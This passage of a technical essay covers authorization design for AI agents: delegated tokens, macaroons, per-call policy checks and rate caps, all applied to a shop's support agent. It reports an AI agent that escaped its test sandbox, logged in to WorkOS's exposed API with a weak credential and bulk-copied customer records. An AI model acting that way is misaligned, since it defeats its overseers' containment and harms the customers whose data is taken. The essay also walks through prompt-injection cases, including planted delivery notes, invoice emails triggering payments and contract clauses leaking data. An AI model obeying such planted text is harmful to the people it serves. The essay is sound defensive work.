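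The same concern explains a ban on token passthrough, in which a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server accepts a token meant for something else and forwards it to a downstream API. An early draft of the MCP security guide warns that this can bypass rate limits, request validation and monitoring that depend on the token's intended recipient. To call another API, an MCP server should obtain a separate token.

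These rules protect only the servers that adopt them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and under it, servers that run as local programs should take their credentials from the environment. In practice this often means one fixed login for every requester. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. Researchers tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

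### `list_orders` and `change_email` without a customer ID

The shop's original functions trust the caller to say whose account to use:

```python
def list_orders(customer_id):
    return db.orders(customer_id)

def change_email(customer_id, new_email):
    db.set_email(customer_id, new_email)
```

The new versions take the customer from the token:

```python
def list_orders(token):
    who = verify(token, service="support-api", right="orders:read")
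    return db.order_summaries(who.customer)

def change_email(token, new_email):
    who = verify(token, service="support-api", right="email:change")
    change = db.save_pending_change(who.customer, new_email)
    send_confirmation_link(db.current_email(who.customer), change)
```

Both functions keep the token out of the model's context, so the model can't print it in a reply. The runtime describes `list_orders` to the model as a function with no arguments, so the model can only call it, and the runtime attaches the token afterward.

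`verify` stops with an error if the signature, expiry time, service or right is wrong. `change_email` sends a link to the old address, and the new address takes effect only after someone opens that link. The shop's account page needs this function, but the shop has decided not to give it to the agent. If a colleague later connects it to the agent by mistake, the authorization server will still not issue the agent a token with the `email:change` right.

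The model can safely supply some identifiers. A customer with three orders has to be able to say which one arrived broken, so `issue_refund` still accepts an order number. The code looks for that number among the orders of the customer identified by the token and returns an error if the order belongs to someone else. The code must check the refund amount separately, because the token establishes only whose order it is.

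### Handing over an open file

With a delegated token, the request still contains a name, such as order 7730, and the API has to check whether the customer has rights to it. Capability tokens combine the name and the right in one object. Hardy explains how they would have protected the compiler. Tymshare would have given it a token for the statistics file, and the user would have given it another for the place where he wanted his debugging output, much like passing someone an open file. The compiler would have written each kind of output through its own token. A user without write access to the billing records would have had no token for them, so typing `(SYSX)BILL` would have achieved nothing.

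Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) gives a modern example. When someone chooses a document in a word processor's "Open" window, the operating system usually gives the program the file's name, and the program can open that file or any other file the person owns. The operating system could instead open the chosen file itself and give the program access to that file alone. The person would click the same buttons, but a malicious word processor could damage only one document.

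The usual alternative is an access control list (ACL), which records who may do what with each resource. Tyler Close's *ACLs don't* argues that adding more entries can't repair such a system. It can't make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, the paper argues, because it loses necessary information as a request passes from one to the next. In the shop, the customer asks the agent for an order, and the agent asks the API. The API finds the agent on its list and returns the order, although the decision should have depended on the customer.

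Close's example is the web browser, which Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, published on the same site, compares to Hardy's compiler. Suppose someone is signed in to her bank and visits a hostile page. The page makes her browser send the bank a payment request, and the browser automatically adds her sign-in cookie. The bank can't tell whether she or the page started the payment. The standard defense is for the bank to put an unguessable secret in its own payment form and reject requests without it. The hostile page can still trigger a request, but it can't include the secret. The secret is therefore authority that a request must carry explicitly, and websites adopted this defense without replacing browsers.

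Close's argument applies to systems that check only the immediate sender. If each call includes a signed token identifying the customer, the shop can keep its access lists and look up the customer instead of the agent. Jerry Leichter made a related complaint about *Capability Myths Demolished* on a cryptography mailing list in 2015. He argued that Miller and colleagues compare capability systems that have clever additions with lists that have none. As a counterexample, he recalled that VMS, an older operating system, could also take into account which program was running. Bill Frantz replied that the paper adds nothing to the capability model, since such systems had existed since the 1970s.

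An agent with the customer's delegated token may also have permissions of its own, for example to write to a log. If it attaches the wrong credential to a request, it repeats the compiler's mistake. Capability tokens prevent this because a token for the log doesn't give access to anything else. With delegated tokens, programmers have to prevent it by specifying in the runtime's code which credential each function uses.

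### Narrowing a token before passing it on

A program often needs to pass on less authority than it has. With token exchange, it has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. The holder adds conditions, called caveats, and whoever receives the token can add more but can't remove any.

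This works through a chain of signatures. Let HMAC be a function that combines a key with a text to produce a signature from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. The API has a secret key *k* and issues a macaroon with the identifier *id* and the signature

s₀ = HMAC(k, id).

To add the caveat c₁, the holder uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), and then s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) for the next caveat.

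The holder passes on *id*, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When the API receives the macaroon, it repeats the calculation from *k* and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. To remove c₂, a recipient would have to present s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂.

Suppose the shop's agent has a macaroon for reading customer 48213's orders and asks a parcel-tracking agent to find her lamp. The runtime could add the caveats "order 7730 only" and "before 14:35" to the macaroon it passes on. If an attacker then takes over the tracking agent through a hostile delivery note, they have a few minutes of access to one order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists other caveats, such as a maximum number of uses or a permitted recipient, but warns that they help only if the service checking the token can interpret them. For example,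 the support API can enforce "order 7730 only", but it can't interpret a caveat such as "only for what the customer meant".

### Revocation, spread and old systems

Miller and colleagues argue that access given through a capability token can be revoked. People used to access control lists often worry that it can't, because an administrator can delete an entry from a list, but whoever has a token keeps it. The owner, however, doesn't have to hand over the original token. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file, she can use a method that dates from 1974. She creates a forwarder that passes his requests to the file, and she keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. If Bob shares his access with Ted, both lose it when Alice uses the switch.

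Critics also worry that tokens will spread, because any program that has one can pass it on. In the systems that Miller and colleagues defend, Alice can send Bob a token only if she already has a token for reaching Bob. So leaving a program unconnected to any program that has tokens is enough to keep it from receiving them.

Both replies depend on the operating system or programming language keeping tokens separate from ordinary data. Miller and colleagues concede that the objections are correct for tokens that can be copied like keys. Web service tokens, including macaroons, are strings of characters that a program can paste into an email. The shop's tokens should therefore expire within minutes, and the API should reject any that the shop has canceled. The authorization server can also bind a token to a cryptographic key in the runtime, so that a thief can't use a copied token without the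 key.

Expiry times are a compromise because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, a token can remain valid after the task is finished or expire halfway through it. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes a broker that issues a separate credential for each action, valid for perhaps 60 seconds. An attacker who takes over the agent then finds almost nothing to steal. He can still make the agent request the next credential, so the design's safety depends on which requests the broker approves.

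Banning people from passing on access can lead them to share passwords instead. Habitat Chronicles observes that assistants often know their boss's password because the system offers no way to share only the calendar. The password also opens the boss's other files, and the logs record everything the assistant does under the boss's name. A token limited to the calendar would give the assistant less access and make the logs more accurate.

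*Capability Myths Demolished* has no answer for companies that would have to rebuild old software. Hardy wrote that some systems that added capability tokens to older mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages, and he concluded that such tokens must be the foundation. Habitat Chronicles is more hopeful and suggests wrapping an existing system in a small program that offers only narrow access to it. Peter Gutmann, on the same mailing list as Leichter, doubted the whole approach. He compared *Capability Myths Demolished* to an imaginary "Monorail Myths Demolished", in which well-chosen examples and untested solutions could defend almost anything.

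The history partly supports Gutmann. Capability systems worked, and Habitat Chronicles reports that some installations of Hardy's KeyKOS kept programs running for years, but every mainstream operating system still uses lists. The shop can avoid this dispute because it doesn't need a new operating system. It can put the new `list_orders` in a small service in front of the old support API. That service still needs the old login and is itself a deputy, but it is a few dozen lines of ordinary code that an engineer can review. If the agent also keeps the old login, Hardy's warning still applies because the agent could bypass the service.

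### Authority that passes through several agents

An agent may hand part of a task to another agent, which may hand part of that to a third. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces how authority can grow along the way:

1. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
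4. The agent passes this request to a finance agent, without passing on the limit that the task was only to read.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.
6. The payment service can confirm which program called it, but can't tell that the payment came from a stranger's email rather than from the user.

Authority grew at step 4 because the finance agent had its own payment rights, and the user's task did not restrict them. If the agent had passed on a token that allowed only reading invoices, and the finance agent had no other credential, the payment service would have refused the payment even if the agent still believed the attacker's text. Giving each agent a narrow token is therefore not enough if some of them also have powerful permanent logins.

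The standards for recording such chains are unfinished. Token exchange lets a token list the earlier programs in a chain, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are no common rules for extending or checking that list. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar gap across several kinds of OAuth token. Both documents are drafts. A company that controls all its agents can set its own rules, but companies whose agents work together have to agree on them.

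Popular frameworks for building agents offer little help. Dantuluri and Sundi list eight requirements for safe delegation, including that every action is traceable to a person's permission, that authority can only shrink when an agent passes it on, and that software outside the model makes each access decision. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight by default. The researchers ran attacks on LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. Applications built with these frameworks aren't necessarily unsafe, but developers have to add an authorization system because none of the three is presented as one.

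MCP does better because it builds on OAuth. It fully meets the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly meets several others, but it has no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. The paper's two tables give MCP different ratings for key rotation, revocation and audit records, so its exact score is uncertain.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker of about 160 lines that checks and narrows tokens outside the model. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked agent limited by the broker could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. These figures follow almost directly from the design, because the simulation assigned small tasks and the broker allowed nothing else. The simulation used no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. The more useful result is that a check took about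 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, so speed is no reason to omit it. One test also confirmed that binding tokens to their holders does not stop an attacker who can pass as the victim's program from using its stolen token.

### When injected text uses rights the requester has

An agent acting with the requester's rights can still harm her. Suppose the shop later lets the agent cancel orders. A customer asks where her lamp is, and a seller's delivery note contains hidden instructions to cancel everything else she has ordered. If the agent obeys, the API accepts the call because the token is hers and she may cancel her own orders. The token shows whose authority the agent is using, but not whether she asked for the cancellation.

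CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to prevent this by setting the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. One model sees only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. Another model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a delivery date. In the shop, the plan would be to find the lamp order, read its delivery note, extract the date and report it. The note could supply a false date but couldn't add a cancellation to the plan. CaMeL also tags each value with its origin and checks the tags before each tool call, so it can, for example, refuse to send private data to an address that came from a stranger's email.

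The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it. CaMeL is least suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the steps depend on the untrusted text.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) instead narrows the user's authority to the task. Trusted software turns each task into a grant that specifies its purpose, the kinds of data the agent may move, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may use, and how many times it may delegate. A monitor outside the model checks every action against the grant. An agent can give another agent a smaller grant but never a larger one, and canceling a grant cancels everything derived from it. In the paper's example, a user wants a confidential contract summarized, and a malicious clause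 tells the agent to send the restrictive terms to an outside web address. The user may well have the right to send data there, but the grant permits sending only to the user, so the monitor blocks the transfer.

The researchers planted attacks in 45 workflows. Two small open models attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of them, and the monitor blocked every attempt. The researchers acknowledge that any correct monitor would have done so, because each attack required something outside the grant. In a more informative test with longer conversations, the monitor reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks.

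Much of this protection may come from restricting where data can go. In a separate set of runs with scripted agents, a plain list of allowed destinations reduced leaks from 73% to 20%, the same as DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard also stopped ten other attacks that the list allowed. In five, an agent acted after the user had canceled the task, and in the other five, it sent the wrong data to an allowed destination.

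The nine remaining leaks all came from a code review task whose proper output was a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can't stop such leaks. If it doesn't look at the content of messages, it can't allow a harmless comment without also allowing one that contains a secret. A filter that looked for secrets stopped every leak, but it also blocked so many legitimate messages that agents completed only 20% of their tasks.

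The shop can avoid much of this problem because its agent replies only to the signed-in customer and her token gives access only to her own data. A reply therefore can't reveal another customer's order. A research assistant that reads private files and posts on public websites doesn't have this protection.

The protection also depends on how narrow the grant is. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded even though the monitor worked correctly. Their prototype creates grants from templates for known tasks. The shop could do the same for "report order status", but a template for "help with anything" would have to include nearly every right the customer has.

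### Customers who cannot sign in

A delegated token starts from a session, which a locked-out customer doesn't have. The session-based ownership check that Stack Overflow proposes would have stopped the Instagram attackers, but it would also stop every owner who had forgotten her password. Account recovery exists for these owners, so the check can't secure it alone. Stack Overflow also says that recovery should require human approval or a hard rule, but doesn't specify what the rule should test.

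A locked-out owner needs another way to authenticate. A sound rule is to accept only proof tied to something the company recorded before the conversation began. An address supplied in the chat fails this test. Several kinds of proof pass it, and each has weaknesses:

| Proof | How a thief could get past it | Which owners can't use it |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the email address on file | Break into the mailbox | Those who have lost the mailbox |
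| A code to the phone number on file | Take over the number with a SIM swap | Those who have changed their number |
| A recovery code saved when opening the account | Trick the owner into revealing it | Those who never saved it or have lost it |
| Approval from a device that is still signed in | Steal the device unlocked | Those who used only one device |
| An identity document that matches existing records | Forge the document | Those whose real name the company never verified |

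For a valuable account, the company can require two of these, or accept one and then wait several days after sending a warning to every address and number on file.

Once someone has passed, the recovery system should issue a token that only allows setting a new password on that account, not reading messages or changing the email address. The owner then signs in normally and gets an ordinary session. Any second factor still applies at sign-in, as it did on Instagram.

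The agent can help a customer recover an account without deciding who owns it. The shop could give it a `start_recovery` function that accepts a username from the chat. This is an exception to the rule against taking a customer's identity from the model, but it is safe because the function only sends a link to the address on file. If someone names another person's account, that person gets an unwanted email and the requester gains nothing. The function should return the same message whether or not the account exists, so a stranger can't use it to find out who shops there. The agent should have no function that completes the recovery or chooses where the link goes.

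Some owners will have none of these proofs. An employee can consider other evidence, but a thief may be able to present it too, so the employee should sometimes refuse. If the shop refuses a customer, she can open a new account and lose little more than her order history. An Instagram user may lose years of photographs or the audience for a business, so Meta has much more reason to ask people to set up a second means of recovery while they can still sign in.

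## Checking the values in each call before it runs

A delegated token identifies the customer for a refund to the support API, but it doesn't establish whether $80 is an acceptable amount, which card should receive it, or whether the shop has already paid the same refund. Software has to determine these from the values in each tool call before the call runs.

Choosing which tools an agent has doesn't control the values in each call, because a company makes that choice once, when it sets up the agent. Mellafe Zuvic calls this choice capability gating and contrasts it with per-call authorization, deciding each time whether this requester may run this function with these values. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also argues for deciding at each call instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

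Runtimes often check a call's format, for example that the amount is a number and the card is a string of digits. This catches garbled calls, but a call to `issue_refund` with order 7730, $80 and a thief's card number has the correct format. To reject it, the software has to compare the card number with the one used to pay for the order.

### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read specific versions of their public source code to see what happens after a model requests a tool call. In particular, he looked for code that checks the call's actual values against a policy and blocks the call if they violate the policy or can't be checked.

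None of the three does this by default:

- LangChain/LangGraph finds the tool by name, usually checks the format of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe calls, but these aren't a dependable veto. They can also add a step for human approval.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets an error message, but LlamaIndex doesn't treat the request as a security event.
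- The Stripe toolkit lets developers list the permitted actions and use a key with restricted rights. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model wrote.

To demonstrate the consequence, he gave LangChain a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999` in a mock payment system. LangChain ran the call, and the account changed. LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test.

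Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call these defaults vulnerabilities. He tested no live service and didn't inspect Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks. He also doesn't claim to have invented per-call authorization. An application built with these frameworks can be safe if its developer adds the check or if the API behind the tool makes it. But a developer who sees a list of permitted tools and a format check may wrongly assume that the framework handles authorization.

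### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic also built a policy check called ScopeGate, which receives each proposed call before the tool does. It uses a policy written by the company and contains no model. Its stages run in this order:

1. Scope: if the policy doesn't list the function, ScopeGate denies the call.
2. Allowed values: if the policy lists the permitted values for an argument, such as an account number, the model's value must be one of them.
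3. Money ceiling: the amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. Protection against repeats: if the policy requires an idempotency key for the function, the runtime must supply one. This is an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a request it has already handled.
5. Default denial: ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage, and it denies the call if the check itself runs into an error.

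The default denial covers functions missing from the policy, but not arguments missing from it. At the second stage, the published algorithm checks an argument only if the policy contains a list for it. If the shop listed `issue_refund` but forgot to restrict `card`, ScopeGate would accept any card.

An earlier prototype had a bug at the third stage. Computers have a value called NaN, for "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A rule that denies amounts greater than $100 therefore lets NaN through. The corrected rule requires the amount to be between zero and the ceiling. NaN fails this test, so ScopeGate denies the call. Programmers can avoid this kind of mistake by writing rules that state what must be true for a call to pass, instead of listing reasons to block it.

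### Why no rule may come from the model

If the model could edit the list of allowed accounts, an attacker's text could make it add the attacker's account and then send money there. Mellafe Zuvic therefore bans all model output from the policy, including output that arrives indirectly. A model may not draft the rules in advance, supply data for them at the start of a session, or update them later.

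Developers can easily overlook ways the agent can change the data a check relies on. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds to any card saved in the customer's profile, and a colleague later gives the agent a function for saving cards. The agent could then save a thief's card and refund an order to it, and both calls would pass the checks. The shop should take the card from the order's payment record, which the agent can't change.

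### How ScopeGate performed

Mellafe Zuvic tried to get 48 calls past ScopeGate using invisible characters, look-alike letters, values of the wrong type and odd amounts. ScopeGate denied all of them. He then had a model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. ScopeGate denied all 29 of the model's unauthorized attempts. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed calls and two produced legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

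All the payments were simulated, and Mellafe Zuvic was testing his own system. The denials were also partly to be expected, since a list with one approved account excludes every other account. The tests were more useful for finding coding mistakes such as the NaN bug. Ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would reject real customers' requests, which vary much more.

### Three refunds at the shop

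Suppose the shop puts a policy check in front of the old `issue_refund`, which still accepts a card number. A signed-in customer paid $120 for the lamp in order 7730. The shop allows refunds only to the card that paid, up to a total of $100 per order. Three requests come out differently:

| Request | Rule that decides it | Result | Is memory of earlier calls needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 to the original card | The card matches the order, and $80 is within the limit | Pay | Only to confirm that this is the first refund |
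| $80 to a new account | The money must go to the card that paid | Deny | No |
| $80 to the original card, five times | Refunds on one order may not exceed $100 in total | Pay once, deny four times | Yes |

ScopeGate's lists can't fully express the card rule, because ScopeGate checks each argument separately. If the customer had paid for two orders with different cards, a list containing both cards would let the model refund either order to either card. The check has to compare the card with the order number in the same call. The shop's narrowed version of `issue_refund` avoids the problem because it has no card argument.

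The repeated refund is harder to stop. Each $80 refund is below a ceiling of $100, so a check that looks at one call at a time would approve all five, for a total of $400. ScopeGate's fourth stage wouldn't prevent this, because it checks only that a key is present and keeps no record of earlier keys. If the runtime creates a new key for every call, the payment service will treat the calls as five different refunds. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) uses refunds as an example of where rules depend on history, such as whether the company has already reimbursed the order.

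The shop therefore needs a running total. If *r* is the amount already refunded on the order and *a* is the new amount, the rule is

r + a ≤ 100.

For the first call, 0 + 80 = 80, so the shop pays. For each of the others, 80 + 80 = 160, so it refuses.

Even this rule can fail if two calls arrive together. Both may read *r* = 0 before either has added its $80, and both will then pass. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization, because each decision was correct when the software made it but was out of date when the money moved. One way to prevent it is to have the database check the limit and reserve the money in a single step:

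```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 80
WHERE id = 7730 AND refunded + 80 <= 100;
```

The runtime sends the money only if this command changes a row. The database applies simultaneous changes to the same row one at a time, so the second call's command runs after the first call's $80 is recorded and changes nothing.

A running total doesn't catch small repeats that stay within its limit. Suppose the payment service pays a $30 refund but its confirmation gets lost, and the agent tries again. The customer would be paid twice, and the $60 total would still be within the limit. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs that left them unsure whether a risky action had succeeded. The rate was 58% when the confirmation got lost and 46% after a timeout.

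Single-use tokens don't solve this, because a system that tracks only used tokens will issue a new one for the new request. Xu and colleagues instead keep a lasting record of what the user confirmed and how many times the action may run. Retries use the same idempotency key, so the payment service can return the earlier result instead of paying again. Their system, CapLease, stopped every repeat they tested. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so a company doesn't need a new kind of token. However, if the payment service doesn't check the key for repeats, a crash between the payment and its confirmation can still lead to a second payment.

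The shop can create such a record when the customer confirms "$30 for order 7730" and use the record's number as the key for any retry. If she later asks for another $20 for the same lamp, she confirms again and the shop creates a new record. *AGATE* (2026) describes grants that combine similar limits on the amount of each call, the total amount and the number of uses.

### Rules from users and models

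In ScopeGate, the company writes the rules by hand. Other designs give some of that work to users or to a model. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds on the permissions that services such as Gmail already publish and asks the user to approve them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write rules for each task, which ordinary code then enforces. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system built mainly at Google, also uses a model, but its rules can refer to what the agent has already done and read.

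| Design | Who writes the rules | What a model does | Protection measured | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The company | Nothing | Denied 48 prepared attacks and 29 adaptive ones | None of ten legitimate calls |
| MiniScope | Service providers, with the user's approval | Plans the task, but doesn't choose permissions | How closely permissions fit the task | 1–6% more running time, and interruptions for approval |
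| Progent | A model, plus any fixed rules from the company | Writes and updates the rules | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change in tasks completed |
| Sapien | A model, working from the user's request | Writes the rules and sometimes judges text | Ruled out 93–95% of attacks | One to five of 97 tasks, and a long wait |

The AgentDojo results for Progent and Sapien aren't comparable. Shi and colleagues counted successful attacks on a working GPT-4o agent, which resisted most attacks even without Progent. Tiffany and colleagues assumed the attacker had complete control of the agent and checked whether the rules would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. This test is much harder, so the lower figure for Sapien doesn't mean Sapien protects less.

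MiniScope uses a solver to find the smallest set of permissions that covers an agent's plan. The user can approve a permission once, for the session or permanently. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's choice in 70–83% of cases. When they differed, the models usually chose more access than the plan required. The solver also identified six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested too much access. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission to modify and delete email, although its interface described it as read-only.

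The solver's idea of "smallest" is open to question because it counts the API functions that a permission allows, so by default a function that deletes email weighs no more than one that reads it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that *MiniScope* doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer. Approvals are also a burden. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on their habits.

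The bigger problem for the shop is that MiniScope doesn't restrict argument values. Once the agent has permission to issue refunds, MiniScope treats all three of the shop's requests alike. Zhu and colleagues chose this design because asking users to approve every recipient and amount could lead them to approve everything without reading.

Progent does check values. Its rules can allow `send_money` only to a particular recipient, for example, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent reads more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A solver that can prove logical statements then compares the new policy P′ with the old one. If

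A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Any other change needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates did.

This is how Progent addresses the danger of letting a model write rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver detects such a change, but whoever approves changes can still let it through. Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% figure while approving every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low figure therefore shows that the model usually wrote good rules, but it is little evidence of the solver's protection. 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the researchers kept the initial rules fixed, and none succeeded when a cautious person reviewed the initial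 rules and every expansion.

Progent has no protection against repeated actions because its rules check only the current call. Xu and colleagues found that it allowed every repeated action they tested.

Progent and Sapien also assume that the user is honest. They protect the user from text someone else has planted, which suits a personal assistant. At a public support desk, the user may be the thief. If he asks for "$80 to my new card", a model that faithfully turns his request into rules will allow the new card. Progent lets a company add fixed rules that override those written for the task, and the shop would need one that forbids other cards.

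### Tasks that don't fit a fixed list

The main objection to fixed rules is that nobody can list the right values in advance for an open-ended task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that a useful agent needs authority that can change with its work. Tiffany and colleagues describe a user who tells a personal assistant to refund whoever sent her money last week. The assistant can't know the recipient or the amount until it reads her transactions. A fixed rule that allows any transfer would let an attacker steal her money with a planted instruction, while a rule that forbids transfers would prevent the refund.

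Sapien handles this with rules about sequences of calls. For this request, the agent must first call `list_transactions`. It may then call `send_money`, but only with a sender and an amount that appear in last week's transactions. If a request refers to instructions elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a web page, Sapien waits until the agent has fetched the page and then writes rules for the tasks on it. Anyone who can edit that page can therefore influence the rules.

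The sequences matter most when an attacker misuses a tool that the task requires. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Sapien's rules excluded 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for a list of permitted tools chosen for each task. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a file the agent was supposed to write. Code can check where a file goes but often can't check whether its contents are true.

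Sapien also blocks some legitimate work. In one case, its rule required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Writing the rules took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model. That delay may be acceptable for an assistant that works in the background for ten minutes, but few customers would wait a minute for a chat window to look up an order.

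The objection is weaker for the shop, whose agent does only two jobs. Its programmers can't list every order and card, but they can write a fixed rule that looks up the right value. A rule such as "the card that paid for this order" covers even orders that don't exist yet. Tiffany and colleagues themselves accept that rules written in advance suit agents with a single purpose.

Some honest customers will still need something the rules forbid. A customer who has closed her old card has a good reason to want an $80 refund sent to a new account, but the policy check will block her request just as it would block a thief's. The agent should pass her to an employee, who still has the old version of `issue_refund`.

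## Limiting volume, irreversible actions and time to detection

Even if a company narrows an agent's functions, ties each call to a customer and checks every value, harmful calls can still get through. The damage then depends on how many succeed, whether anyone can undo them and how soon somebody notices. Tools built for employees often have weak protections in all three areas, because employees work slowly and usually realize when they have made a serious mistake.

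### The WorkOS incident of October 2026

WorkOS sells sign-in and access control software to companies. In October 2026, an AI agent copied records in bulk from an internal tool that WorkOS's sales and customer-facing staff used to look up accounts. The tool combined contact details and account histories with excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations.

The agent came from outside WorkOS. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher was running it in cybersecurity benchmark tests when it escaped its isolated environment. It found the tool's API on the internet and logged in with a predictable credential. This was not a confused deputy problem, because the agent wasn't using a requester's trust or a company's service on anyone's behalf. But a company's own agent could do the same things after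 logging in.

The first confirmed access was on October 25, and the bulk retrieval took place on October 30. That day an employee noticed unusually high usage of a system connected to the tool. WorkOS traced the queries to the tool and cut off public access, but the retrieval had already ended. The company names four gaps:

1. Anyone on the internet could reach the API, which should have been private.
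2. The API accepted a weak credential meant for programmers' own machines.
3. The API had no rate limit, which is a cap on calls in a given period.
4. Monitoring didn't detect the agent for five days.

The tool could have let a program read accounts one after another, as fast as the program could run. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but not this one.

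WorkOS hasn't published the number of records taken. Its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence that the agent had reached production services. The researcher later came forward, and a forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to the company's logs, so the attribution is well supported. The claim that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody is based on the researcher's word.

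### How a cap bounds the harm

Suppose the shop's `find_customer` returns one record per call and has no limit. An agent that makes one call a second for five days can read

5 × 86,400 = 432,000 records,

which is 86% of the shop's customers. One call a second is slow for a program, so an alarm that looks only for sudden bursts might miss it.

If the shop caps a function at *c* uses a day and stops an attack within *d* days, the number of uses can't exceed

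c × d.

If the shop caps email changes at 100 a day and detects a problem within two days, the harm is limited to 200 accounts. The shop doesn't let its agent call `change_email`, but the website's account page still uses it, so the cap should be in the function itself, where it covers every program that calls it.

| Limit | Stopped after 2 days | Stopped after 5 days | Stopped after 44 days, as in the Instagram breach |
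|---|---|---|---|
| None, at one call a second | 172,800 | 432,000 | All 500,000 |
| 300 a day | 600 | 1,500 | 13,200 |
| 100 a day | 200 | 500 | 4,400 |

The bound holds only if the shop counts correctly. The cap has to cover all customers together, because a limit of one change per account still lets a thief who has broken into 1,000 accounts change 1,000 addresses. It should also apply to any 24-hour period rather than reset at midnight. Otherwise an attack that runs for two days from noon spans three calendar days and can change 300 addresses. For functions that read data, the shop should count records instead of calls. The shop should measure the two days up to the moment somebody turns the function off, which may be long after an alarm sounds on a Friday night.

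A cap also does little to stop a patient thief. If he changes three addresses a day, he stays far below the cap of 100 and reaches 200 accounts in 67 days. The shop is more likely to learn of him from customers than from its counters.

### When honest customers reach the cap

The shop can set the cap from its logs. If customers change 30 addresses on an ordinary day and 80 on the busiest day of the year, a cap of 100 leaves some room. But if a popular email provider announces that it is closing, 300 customers may want a new address on the same day. A thief can also use up the cap, and then honest customers can't change their addresses until the thief stops.

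Raising the cap to 300 would serve everyone on the busy day, but it would triple the possible harm. It is better to send the extra 200 requests to employees. If 40 employees share them equally, each handles five, which takes half an hour at six minutes a request. The employees' changes need a separate allowance, and the log should name the employee who made each one. Customers will wait longer, and those with an urgent reason will be annoyed.

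Functions that let an owner cancel a pending change or freeze her account should stay available after the cap is reached, because she needs them most during an attack. By contrast, The Copenhagen Book, a guide to web security, recommends strict rate limits on all functions that send email. The shop's `start_recovery` needs one because a stranger could otherwise flood a customer's mailbox with recovery links.

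### Damage by agents without an attacker

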